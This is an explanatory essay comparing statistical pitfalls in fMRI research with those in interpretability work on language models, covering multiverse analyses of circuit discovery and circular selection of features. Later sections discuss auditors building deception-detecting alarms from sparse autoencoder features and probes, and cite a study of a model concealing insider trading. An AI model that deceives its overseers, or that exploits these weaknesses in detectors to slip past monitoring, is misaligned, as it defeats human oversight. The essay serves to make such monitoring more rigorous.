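Carp reanalysed a published fMRI experiment to find out how much the analyst's choices matter. In the experiment, 13 volunteers pressed a button on most trials but had to hold back when they received a stop signal. Carp compared brain activity on trials where they successfully held back with activity on ordinary trials.

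Neuroimagers call the sequence of steps from raw scans to results a pipeline. Carp varied ten steps, with two to four options for each, such as blurring the images by 4, 8 or 12 millimetres. Combining the options in every possible way gave 6,912 pipelines. For each pipeline, Carp then used five methods for deciding which voxels were significant, which produced 34,560 maps in total.

Of the brain's voxels, 90.3% were significant in at least one map, but none were significant in every map. The share of voxels that were significant in a single map ranged from 0% to 26.3%. The strongest activation in the left hemisphere appeared in 672 different places, depending on the pipeline.

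These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since one unusual combination of analysis choices out of 34,560 is enough to make a voxel significant or prevent a unanimous result. The significance methods also differed in strictness. In the median map, 12.8% of the brain was significant under the most lenient method and 0.16% under the strictest, though both were meant to hold false positives to 5%.

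Some results were much steadier. The most consistent voxel was significant in 93% of the maps. In the right inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers associate with holding back a response, the figure reached 77%. Carp concluded that the original study's findings largely held up, but that the strength and exact location of the activation were much less certain.

The grid gave equal weight to every combination of analysis choices, including some that researchers may seldom use. It therefore shows how much results could vary, but doesn't measure the variation among working neuroimagers.

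### Seventy teams and one dataset

In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured how much results depend on the analyst by giving 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team analysed the data in its own way, and no two used the same pipeline. The teams answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity.

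According to *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% (4 teams) for some hypotheses to 84.3% (59 teams) for another. On the most divisive hypothesis, 37.1% (26 teams) answered yes, so two teams chosen at random would disagree 47% of the time. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams differed from the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

The teams agreed much more closely on the maps behind these answers. These maps give each voxel a number for the strength of the evidence, before the analyst applies a significance threshold. *Go Figure* points out that many teams' maps were strongly correlated at this stage, and that people who cite the study usually mention only the disagreement. In one comparison, maps from 32 teams had a correlation above 0.7 with the average pattern, and only three had one below 0.2.

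Teams with similar maps can give opposite answers when their values fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. If the cutoff is 3.1, a team with a value of 3.2 in the region answers yes and a team with 3.0 answers no. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall strength. If every value in one map is 80% of the value in another, the two maps correlate perfectly, but far fewer voxels may pass the cutoff in the weaker map.

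Germani, Fromont and Maumet (2023), in *Uncovering Communities of Pipelines in the Task-fMRI Analytical Space*, ran 24 analysis pipelines on scans of people moving a hand, a foot or the tongue. For the right hand, the pipelines produced similar overall patterns, but a typical map had 2,786 significant voxels in one group of pipelines and 796 in another. The two groups differed mainly in whether the analyst had allowed the expected blood-flow response to shift in time.

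The 70 teams largely agreed on where activity was relatively strong, but often disagreed on whether it was strong enough to count. That is more reassuring about the data than about the published literature, where conclusions are usually yes or no. Publishing the map without a threshold would let readers see how close each decision was.

### Competing explanations of a small network

Interpretability has no equivalent of the 70-team study, but it does have a well-known dispute over how small networks perform the group operations they have learned, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave competing explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how both explanations passed peer review and seemed credible, although they contradicted each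 other. In 2025 Wu and colleagues brought them under a single framework. Both turned out to be partly right, but differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for common standards for auditing interpretability research. The case shows that analysts' choices can mislead a field for a while even when the network is small enough to study thoroughly. One dispute can't show how common the problem is, so researchers have to vary the choices systematically to find out.

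### From edge scores to circuits

Most automated methods for finding circuits give a score to each connection between two components, called an edge, and keep the edges with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a problem of estimation from a sample. For an edge $e$, an input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, the score is

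$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the activation that the edge carries when the model runs on $x$, and $Y$ measures the model's output, for example how strongly the output favors the right answer. The score is the change in output when the researcher patches in the activation from the altered input. The researcher averages the scores over many inputs and applies a cutoff.

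In GPT-2, an edge's score varied considerably from input to input. When Méloux and colleagues computed the scores exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. Exact scores take a lot of computing, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. With one common estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

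Variation between inputs doesn't necessarily make circuits unstable by itself, because averaging reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a 10% error can still move an edge across the cutoff, and an edge is either in the circuit or left out. The significance threshold had the same effect on the 70 teams' results.

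Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original inputs, sampling at random with repeats allowed, and found a circuit for each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges with that overlap would share about 14 edges. The average rose to about 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and to 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

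That variation is sampling noise, since the method stayed the same. To measure the effect of the analyst's choices, Méloux and colleagues held the data fixed and ran seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. The typical circuit for this task had 28 edges. Another combination gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were also in the typical circuit (an overlap of 0.086).

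The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit of nine edges shared only one with the typical circuit of six. However, both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so it isn't very surprising that they have little in common. The result for years is stronger evidence, because both of those circuits matched the model on about 80% of inputs.

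On a third task, subject-verb agreement, overlaps stayed at 0.53 or above. Yet those circuits differed from the model on about three quarters of inputs, so high overlap doesn't mean that a circuit works. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8, but researchers who use that threshold would still need to check the circuit's accuracy separately.

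### A multiverse of circuits

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results, as Carp did for fMRI before the method had a name. Mahale (2026) did the same for circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale asks whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Two competent auditors who examine the same model with the same tool should file compatible statements.

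The model was GPT-2 and the task was again indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the method for scoring edges
- the way of switching off edges outside the circuit
- the altered inputs that supply replacement activations
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the prompt template
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Mahale preregistered a plan to run 18,480 combinations of analysis options, with each option taken from published code. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

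A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $N$ is the number of circuits and $n_c$ the number that received statement $c$, the probability that two randomly chosen circuits receive different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

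Mahale calls this the flip rate, and it was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5%. This fell short of even the loosest standard in the plan, which required one statement to cover 80%.

Mahale then calculated how often two circuits would disagree if auditors had agreed on one of the choices in advance. The last two rows of the table compare circuits of equal size, although size is a result of the analysis rather than one of the seven choices.

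| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Altered inputs | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Way of switching off edges | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size accounts for most of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. About a third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. The two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other, could both be true of a single ranking of edges. The ten highest-scoring edges might lie mostly in late layers, while the top 10,000, which include those ten, lie mostly in early ones.

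Size also explains much of another result, that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all ten. Going by Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs were so unequal in size that their overlap could not have exceeded 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size agree.

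The 27% disagreement rate includes the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, all of which received the same statement. Their agreement was almost guaranteed, because a circuit that large reaches components throughout the model. Without them, the flip rate for pairs of equal size is about 45%. An auditor who wants a circuit small enough to understand should expect disagreement closer to 45% than to 27%.

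### Comparisons with chance and with the 70 teams

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the random ones. The difference was clearest for the smallest circuits, those with 10 edges, where the flip rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits had the lower flip rate, at 67.7% against 73.2%, because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component and so always get the same statement. Circuit discovery does find something about the model, even though the statements it leads to depend heavily on the settings.

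The 73.2% flip rate isn't comparable to the disagreement among the 70 fMRI teams, because two random picks from nine equally common statements differ 89% of the time, while two random yes-or-no answers differ only half the time. Mahale's simplest kind of statement had two possible values and flipped in 39.5% of pairs. The probability that two of the 70 teams disagreed ranged from about 11% to 47%, depending on the hypothesis. On this rough comparison, circuits look about as sensitive to the analyst's choices as the more disputed fMRI results. But the teams chose their own pipelines, while Mahale counted every combination of choices equally, whether or not anyone would use it.

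The study covers one small model and one task. The discarded combinations were also spread unevenly across the four metrics. For the metric that measures how much damage removing a circuit does, 3,947 of 3,960 combinations remained, and these supplied more than half of the remaining circuits. Only 877 remained for the metric that measures how well a circuit works alone. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M, which has a different architecture, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

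### Different circuits, same mechanism

Differences between reported circuits would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. If a model has several routes to the same answer, two analysts could report different edges and still have found the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this.

The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, making 75 in all.

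Circuits from different word-frequency bands had average overlaps of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits extracted twice from the same band, with new samples of words, overlapped hardly more, at 0.39 to 0.80. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that models handle rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the edges that differed between conditions do. They started from the edges common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Across the five models, this percentage ranged from 81% to 97%. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

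To check that the method could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small networks to follow two rules. One token determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Switching off groups of components confirmed that six of the networks used separate parts for the two rules. In those networks, the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them.

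Some differences between the circuits did matter. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That explanation is plausible, but some circuits still can't replace others. The evidence is limited to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on the copying task and a smaller replication with subject–verb agreement.

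### Mahale's reply

Mahale responds that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, because they get different examples right. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

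Kappa is 1 when verdicts are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Mahale reports 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing which examples one circuit got right therefore barely helps predict another circuit's results.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Accuracy was as low as 51% for some circuit sizes. That is about chance if a circuit only has to choose between two names, and circuits performing at chance will often give different answers. The seed also selects which prompts a run uses, and Mahale doesn't say whether all circuits were then tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, comparing their answers one by one would give a kappa near zero regardless of how the circuits worked.

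Makou and colleagues have a similar problem, because the agreement they report between circuits is roughly what chance would produce. Pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, which they take as a sign that the circuits work alike. But two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. Their circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. Their case therefore depends on the experiments with added edges, which are more convincing.

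The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one method and one threshold for each model, and their circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the whole method and included circuits that barely worked. It may well be that good circuits for a task are largely interchangeable and that many defensible settings don't produce them. One test would be to run only the accurate circuits from a study like Mahale's on the same prompts and check whether the edges most of them share are enough for the task.

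Even if every circuit captured the same mechanism, that would support only some of the claims researchers make, such as "the model copies the word that followed last time". Claims about which edges do the copying, or whether they lie in early or late layers, would still be unsupported, because those details change with the settings. Mahale's claims are about such details, as are many published descriptions of circuits.

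### What a multiverse analysis can settle

In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis as a remedy for flexibility in analysis. If researchers report every defensible analysis, they can't pick a favourable one, and readers can see which choices a conclusion depends on. The method suits neural networks because a researcher can rerun an analysis thousands of times without recruiting participants. Computing time can still be a limit. Makou and colleagues used a slower method than Mahale's and needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their 75 circuits, or nearly ten hours per circuit.

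Analysts still have to choose which pipelines to include in the multiverse. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every pipeline is correct. A bad pipeline therefore counts as much as a good one. For example, a quarter of Carp's pipelines did not correct for head movement in the statistical model.

Leaving options out also affects the result. Mahale's multiverse included only options available in one software library. Including the missing options would lower the 73.2% flip rate if they mostly led to the statement "early layers, distributed", so the restriction doesn't justify treating that rate as a lower bound for the field as a whole, as the paper does.

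Near-duplicate pipelines can also distort a count of how many analyses agree. In the hand-movement scans, Germani and colleagues found that pipelines differing only in how much they blurred the images ended up in the same group more than 99% of the time. Including both versions doubles the number of pipelines but adds almost no information. If a report says that 90% of analyses agree, many of them could be the same analysis with slightly different settings.

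For the same reason, researchers can't treat the results as separate studies and average away the error. If $n$ analyses of the same data each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 55 analyses each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of about $0.80\,\sigma^2$. If they came from separate studies, it would be about $0.02\,\sigma^2$. Averaging removes some of the variation between pipelines, but the analyses all share the errors that come from scanning the same people. Methods for combining a multiverse of analyses have to account for these shared errors. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis* works on this problem using maps from 55 of the 70 teams.

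A multiverse analysis is better at exposing a fragile conclusion than at proving a solid one. When defensible analyses disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis as well as the data, but analyses that all agree may still share a mistake. Running many analyses also makes it easier to find an attractive result by accident. *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses* describes a dilemma for young fields, which need to explore different analyses while limiting false discoveries.

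### Standard settings

Researchers could also agree on one set of options. This would make results comparable and leave less room for choosing a favourable analysis, but fixing only one option would probably not be enough. By Mahale's figures, auditors using the same metric would still disagree in 59.4% of pairs. Fixing several options might work better, but the published rates only cover fixing one at a time.

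A standard that works for one task may also miss what matters in another. When Germani and colleagues analysed right-hand movements, the pipelines' results differed mainly with the software and the model of the blood-flow response. For the right foot, the number of corrections for head movement mattered more. These patterns were mostly stable across groups of volunteers, so they depended more on the task than on who was scanned.

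Standards are most useful for choices that change what is being measured. One such choice is which edges to keep when testing a circuit. Some researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, while others keep only the edges that the search selected. Makou and colleagues scored the same shared core both ways, and in the largest model the accuracy differed by 85 percentage points. Averaging can't reconcile these scores, because they measure different things. Researchers should state which method they use, and Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected edges.

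Circuit size is also the analyst's choice. Two analysts who report circuits of 10 and 10,000 edges do not necessarily disagree about the model. They could both report results at several agreed sizes to show whether the smaller circuit is part of the larger one.

Other choices, such as the seed or the sample of prompts, are unrelated to the question being studied. Using the same ones every time would make results match without making them more accurate, so it is better to vary them and combine the results. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

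The auditor could treat the deception alarm in the same way. Training SAEs on three layers, with three dictionary sizes and five seeds, gives 45 dictionaries. Choosing the deception feature in each with two sets of example passages gives 90 alarms. The auditor then runs all 90 on the same new passages and counts how many go off for each passage. If 85 alarms go off for a forged invoice, the warning hardly depends on the settings. If only 40 do, the auditor should check which choices separate those 40 from the rest. If the alarms split by seed, a majority vote over seeds would be safer than any single alarm. If they split by layer, the model may represent the forgery at one stage of processing and not at another, in which case the auditor has to choose a layer and justify the choice.

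## Selecting and testing on the same data

For each of those 90 alarms, the auditor scores thousands of features on the example passages and keeps the one that best separates the deceptive passages from the honest ones. That feature's score on those passages will usually be too high, because it ranks first partly by responding to deception and partly because the auditor happened to collect passages that suit it. Repeating the search with other seeds and layers doesn't remove the problem, because each new search also favours features that suit the passages by chance.

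Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to measure and to measure it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) explains that reusing data is harmless if the result would be independent of the selection rule when there is no effect. For example, an analyst who locates the amygdala from anatomy alone can measure its response on all the data, because the anatomy carries no information about the noise in the signal.

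Sorting data into groups can be as circular as selecting the strongest result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes a study in which a treatment has no overall effect on how fast neurons fire. When the researchers group the neurons by their firing rate before the treatment, the slow ones seem to speed up. Some of those neurons were slow only by chance and then returned to their usual rate. An auditor who sorts features on one sample of text, finetunes the model and then measures the features on another sample could see the same pattern in features that finetuning did not change.

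### The best of 10,000 features

Suppose the auditor scores each feature by its average activation on deceptive passages minus its average on honest ones, divided by the standard error of that difference. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$z_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true effect and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If none of 10,000 features has anything to do with deception, every $\theta_i$ is 0 and the scores are all noise. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.9 on average, so the top-scoring feature will seem strongly related to deception. On new passages the noise is independent of the noise in the first set, so the same feature's expected score is 0.

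If every feature instead has a small true effect of 0.5, the best one will score about 4.4 on the passages used for the search and 0.5 on new ones. That feature does respond to deception, but the search makes its effect look almost nine times as large as it is.

Real features often fire together, which makes their noise similar and the inflation smaller. Collecting four times as many passages also helps, because it halves the standard error. A selected feature that is still 3.9 standard errors too high is then off by half as much in units of activation.

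### False alarms and exaggerated effects

Circular analysis is easy to confuse with multiple testing, where running many tests produces many false alarms. If the auditor tests 10,000 useless features at the 5% level, about 500 will pass. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. One common correction requires a score of about 4.4, which the best of 10,000 useless features will seldom reach.

A stricter threshold doesn't correct the size of an effect, however. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 features have a true effect of 2 and the rest have none. About eight of the 1,000 will pass the threshold, and there is less than a 5% chance that any useless feature will. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that the features on the list are real. But their average score is

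$$E[z \mid z > c] = \theta + \frac{\phi(c-\theta)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta)}$$

where $c$ is the threshold, $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. With $\theta = 2$ and $c = 4.42$, the average is about 4.75. On fresh passages it would be 2.

The auditor would have found real features but more than doubled their apparent effect. This exaggeration matters a great deal for an alarm, because the true size of the effect determines how many deceptive passages the alarm will catch.

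### How noise produced 90% accuracy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis was circular, and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and many of the distortions might be small.

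Researchers used data from volunteers who looked at pictures of objects to show how large the distortion can be. In some runs the volunteers judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the runs to pick voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When they repeated these steps on random numbers, the accuracy was just as high.

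Splitting the runs didn't help because the researchers had already used the test runs to help choose the voxels. A voxel was more likely to be chosen if its noise happened to follow the same pattern in odd and even runs. When the researchers chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75%. The circular analysis had overstated a real finding about object type and made an unsupported finding about the task look equally good.

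An auditor would repeat this mistake by choosing the 50 features that best separate all the passages, then training a classifier on half of them and testing it on the other half.

Circularity can also arise when researchers select voxels using a comparison related to the one they test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. This difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been selected only because noise raised their response to A.

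Even rules that look unrelated to the test can cause bias. Suppose the auditor keeps features with high overall activity, measured by adding the average for deceptive passages, $\bar{D}$, to the average for honest ones, $\bar{H}$. The auditor then tests the difference between the two. If the noise in the two averages is independent, the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference have the covariance

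$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) - \text{Var}(\bar{H})$$

This is zero only if the two averages are equally noisy. With 100 deceptive and 400 honest passages, $\bar{D}$ has about four times the variance of $\bar{H}$. The auditor will therefore tend to keep features whose deceptive average is too high by chance. Collecting equal numbers of each kind of passage largely solves the problem.

### Correlations that were too high

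The best-known dispute over circular analysis concerned links between brain activity and personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that personality scales seldom have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI measures seldom above 0.7. Under the formula for attenuation, even a perfect true correlation would then appear as about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, which they gave as 0.74.

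Yet many published correlations were higher. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress at being left out of a game. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain region's response to angry speech.

Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in more than 50 such papers. In 54% of the papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel's activity with the personality measure, selected voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

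To show how selecting and testing on the same data can produce strong correlations by chance, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations and reported an average correlation of −0.87 over those same days. There is no reason to expect those stocks to track the temperature afterward.

Circular analysis can also create a difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, researchers chose a voxel in one brain region because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. They then reported a correlation of 0.88 for men and −0.03 for women. The selection inflated the men's figure but not the women's, so the contrast could have appeared in random data. Similarly, a feature that the auditor picked using English passages will tend to look worse on French ones, even if it works equally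 well in both languages. A fair comparison also needs English passages that were not used to pick the feature.

### What the critics conceded

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that the criticised studies had used a valid method. Testing every voxel with a proper correction for multiple comparisons shows where a correlation exists, and they held that the reported correlation value only describes the voxels that passed. They accepted that such values are biased, but used Vul and colleagues' own survey to estimate the bias at about 0.12, which they called "rather modest".

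Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"*, rejected that estimate because it compared the average circular correlation with the average independent one, while the inflation in any one study depends on its sample size, noise and true effect. They knew of only one reanalysis of real data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. They also pointed out that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in their survey came from circular analyses.

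Researchers also drew conclusions from these figures. One paper reported that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a questionnaire, but only the 74% figure came from a circular analysis.

In another reply, *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) objected to the ceiling of 0.74. Reliability limits the correlation in the population, but the correlation in a small sample can be higher by chance. For example, they considered an observed correlation of 0.9 in 25 people consistent with a true correlation of 0.7. Their interval was approximate, and the more accurate method they mention gives a range of 0.78 to 0.96, which excludes 0.7. But the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 had only 12 people on average. For a sample of that size, the same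 method gives a range of 0.67 to 0.97, so the objection holds for those studies.

The most useful reply, *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009), agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 people and a significance level of 0.001, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, the estimates that reach significance will therefore average 0.73. Choosing brain regions in advance doesn't prevent this inflation if researchers emphasise only the significant results. In one example Yarkoni cites, a study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a later study of 53 people found −0.28.

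Vul and colleagues accepted that small samples make the inflation worse, and they did not object to a properly corrected search for regions where a correlation exists. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, largely agreed with both sides that correction can make a finding that some correlation exists valid, while its reported size remains far too high. Lazar, in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"* (2009), added that the inflation is ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI.

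Five participants in the debate, including Vul and Nichols, later co-wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions are common and severe errors less common. They still disagreed about whether researchers should ever publish circular estimates, even with a warning. Neuroimagers thus kept many of their claims about where effects exist but lost confidence in many claims about how strong those effects are.

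### Labels from the top examples

If someone describes a feature from the 20 passages that activate it most and then cites the same 20 as evidence for the description, the argument is circular. Scoring the description on new passages avoids this, but the score can still mislead if the new passages come from the same collection of text.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with BERT, an early language model from Google. They found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. They traced this "interpretability illusion" partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection, so checking more sentences from the same collection would not have exposed it.

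The top examples are also a poor guide to what sets off an alarm, because weaker activations can trigger it too. Suppose 1,000 passages in a sample of a million pass the alarm's threshold. A description based on the top 20 uses only the most extreme 2% of those passages. The auditor should also read passages just above the threshold, from more than one source.

### The best layer or feature

Choosing the layer with the highest test score is a mild form of circular analysis. Suppose a probe is truly 80% accurate in each of 32 layers, and the auditor tests every layer on the same 200 passages. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors in different layers were unrelated, the best layer would appear to be about 86% accurate. But a passage that is hard in one layer is usually hard in the next. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best layer would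 appear to be about 83% accurate.

The number of features is much larger. If 10,000 features each fired at random on half of the 200 passages, the best would appear about 64% accurate, but none would do better than chance on new passages. Neuroimagers often select a connected block of voxels, which limits how closely the selection can fit the noise, but an auditor who picks features from a dictionary has no such constraint.

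Later work has tested how well features and probes generalise to new data. Méloux and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs often fail to generalise across settings or tasks. Heindrich and colleagues looked for features that detect whether a question is answerable. On new datasets, some of these features did little better than chance, while others did better than a probe trained on the raw activations.

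In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one at least 96% of the time. These results make a trained probe a serious alternative to the auditor's single feature, but they don't guarantee that it will detect other kinds of deception.

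An alarm can be less accurate on new material because it was chosen for its score on the original passages, or because the new material is of a different kind. Suppose an alarm is 90% accurate on the passages used to choose it, 82% on fresh passages of the same kind, and 70% on a new kind of deception. Selection then accounts for 8 points of the loss and the change of material for 12. An auditor who had only the 90% and 70% figures couldn't tell whether to search more carefully or to collect more varied examples.

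### Circuits and steering

When researchers search for a circuit, some edges pass the cutoff only because their effect happens to be larger on the chosen prompts than it is in general. The circuit is therefore partly fitted to those prompts, and its accuracy on them is likely to overstate its accuracy on new ones.

Makou and colleagues found that common-word circuits scored lower when tested on rare words. This drop measures how much new material lowers the score, not how much reusing prompts inflates it. A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring the same circuit on the prompts used to find it, on new prompts from the same template, and on prompts from a new template.

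Steering involves similar choices. A researcher may try several strengths, layers and features on one set of prompts and report the combination that works best. Suppose every combination has a true success rate of 30%, and the researcher tests each on the same 100 prompts. If the results were independent, the best of 10 combinations would appear to succeed about 37% of the time, and the best of 600 about 44%. Trying 60 times as many combinations only doubles the overestimate, so reusing the prompts is unsafe even after a small search. In practice, the overestimate is smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar results.

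Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varied widely across inputs. Many vectors still worked on reworded prompts, but those for several concepts failed. These results concern the vectors themselves, so they don't measure how much less effective a tuned steering strength is on new prompts. A researcher can measure that by tuning the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another.

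Leaving out failures after a test can inflate a success rate in the same way. This happened when Jedryszek and Crook excluded features without a usable description.

### Split data and nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. For fMRI, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend selecting voxels on odd-numbered runs and testing them on even-numbered ones. Nichols objected in the joint paper that research budgets are too small to require what amounts to two experiments. The objection is reasonable for fMRI, where each volunteer needs hours in a scanner, but a researcher studying a language model can often generate thousands of new prompts in an afternoon. Realistic examples of a model choosing to deceive are harder to get, so the objection still partly applies to the auditor.

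Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The auditor divides the passages into, say, five parts, selects on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The auditor has to redo the whole selection each time, including the choice of feature. In nested cross-validation, the auditor also cross-validates within the four parts to choose settings such as the layer and the threshold.

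The five rounds may choose five different features, so the average score measures the selection procedure rather than any particular alarm. The score is useful for comparing methods, but before deploying one alarm, the auditor should still test it on passages that weren't used to choose it.

Cross-validation can also introduce errors of its own. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four runs and two conditions, A and B. The signal is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, regardless of condition. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so A and B have the same average signal and an ordinary test finds no difference.

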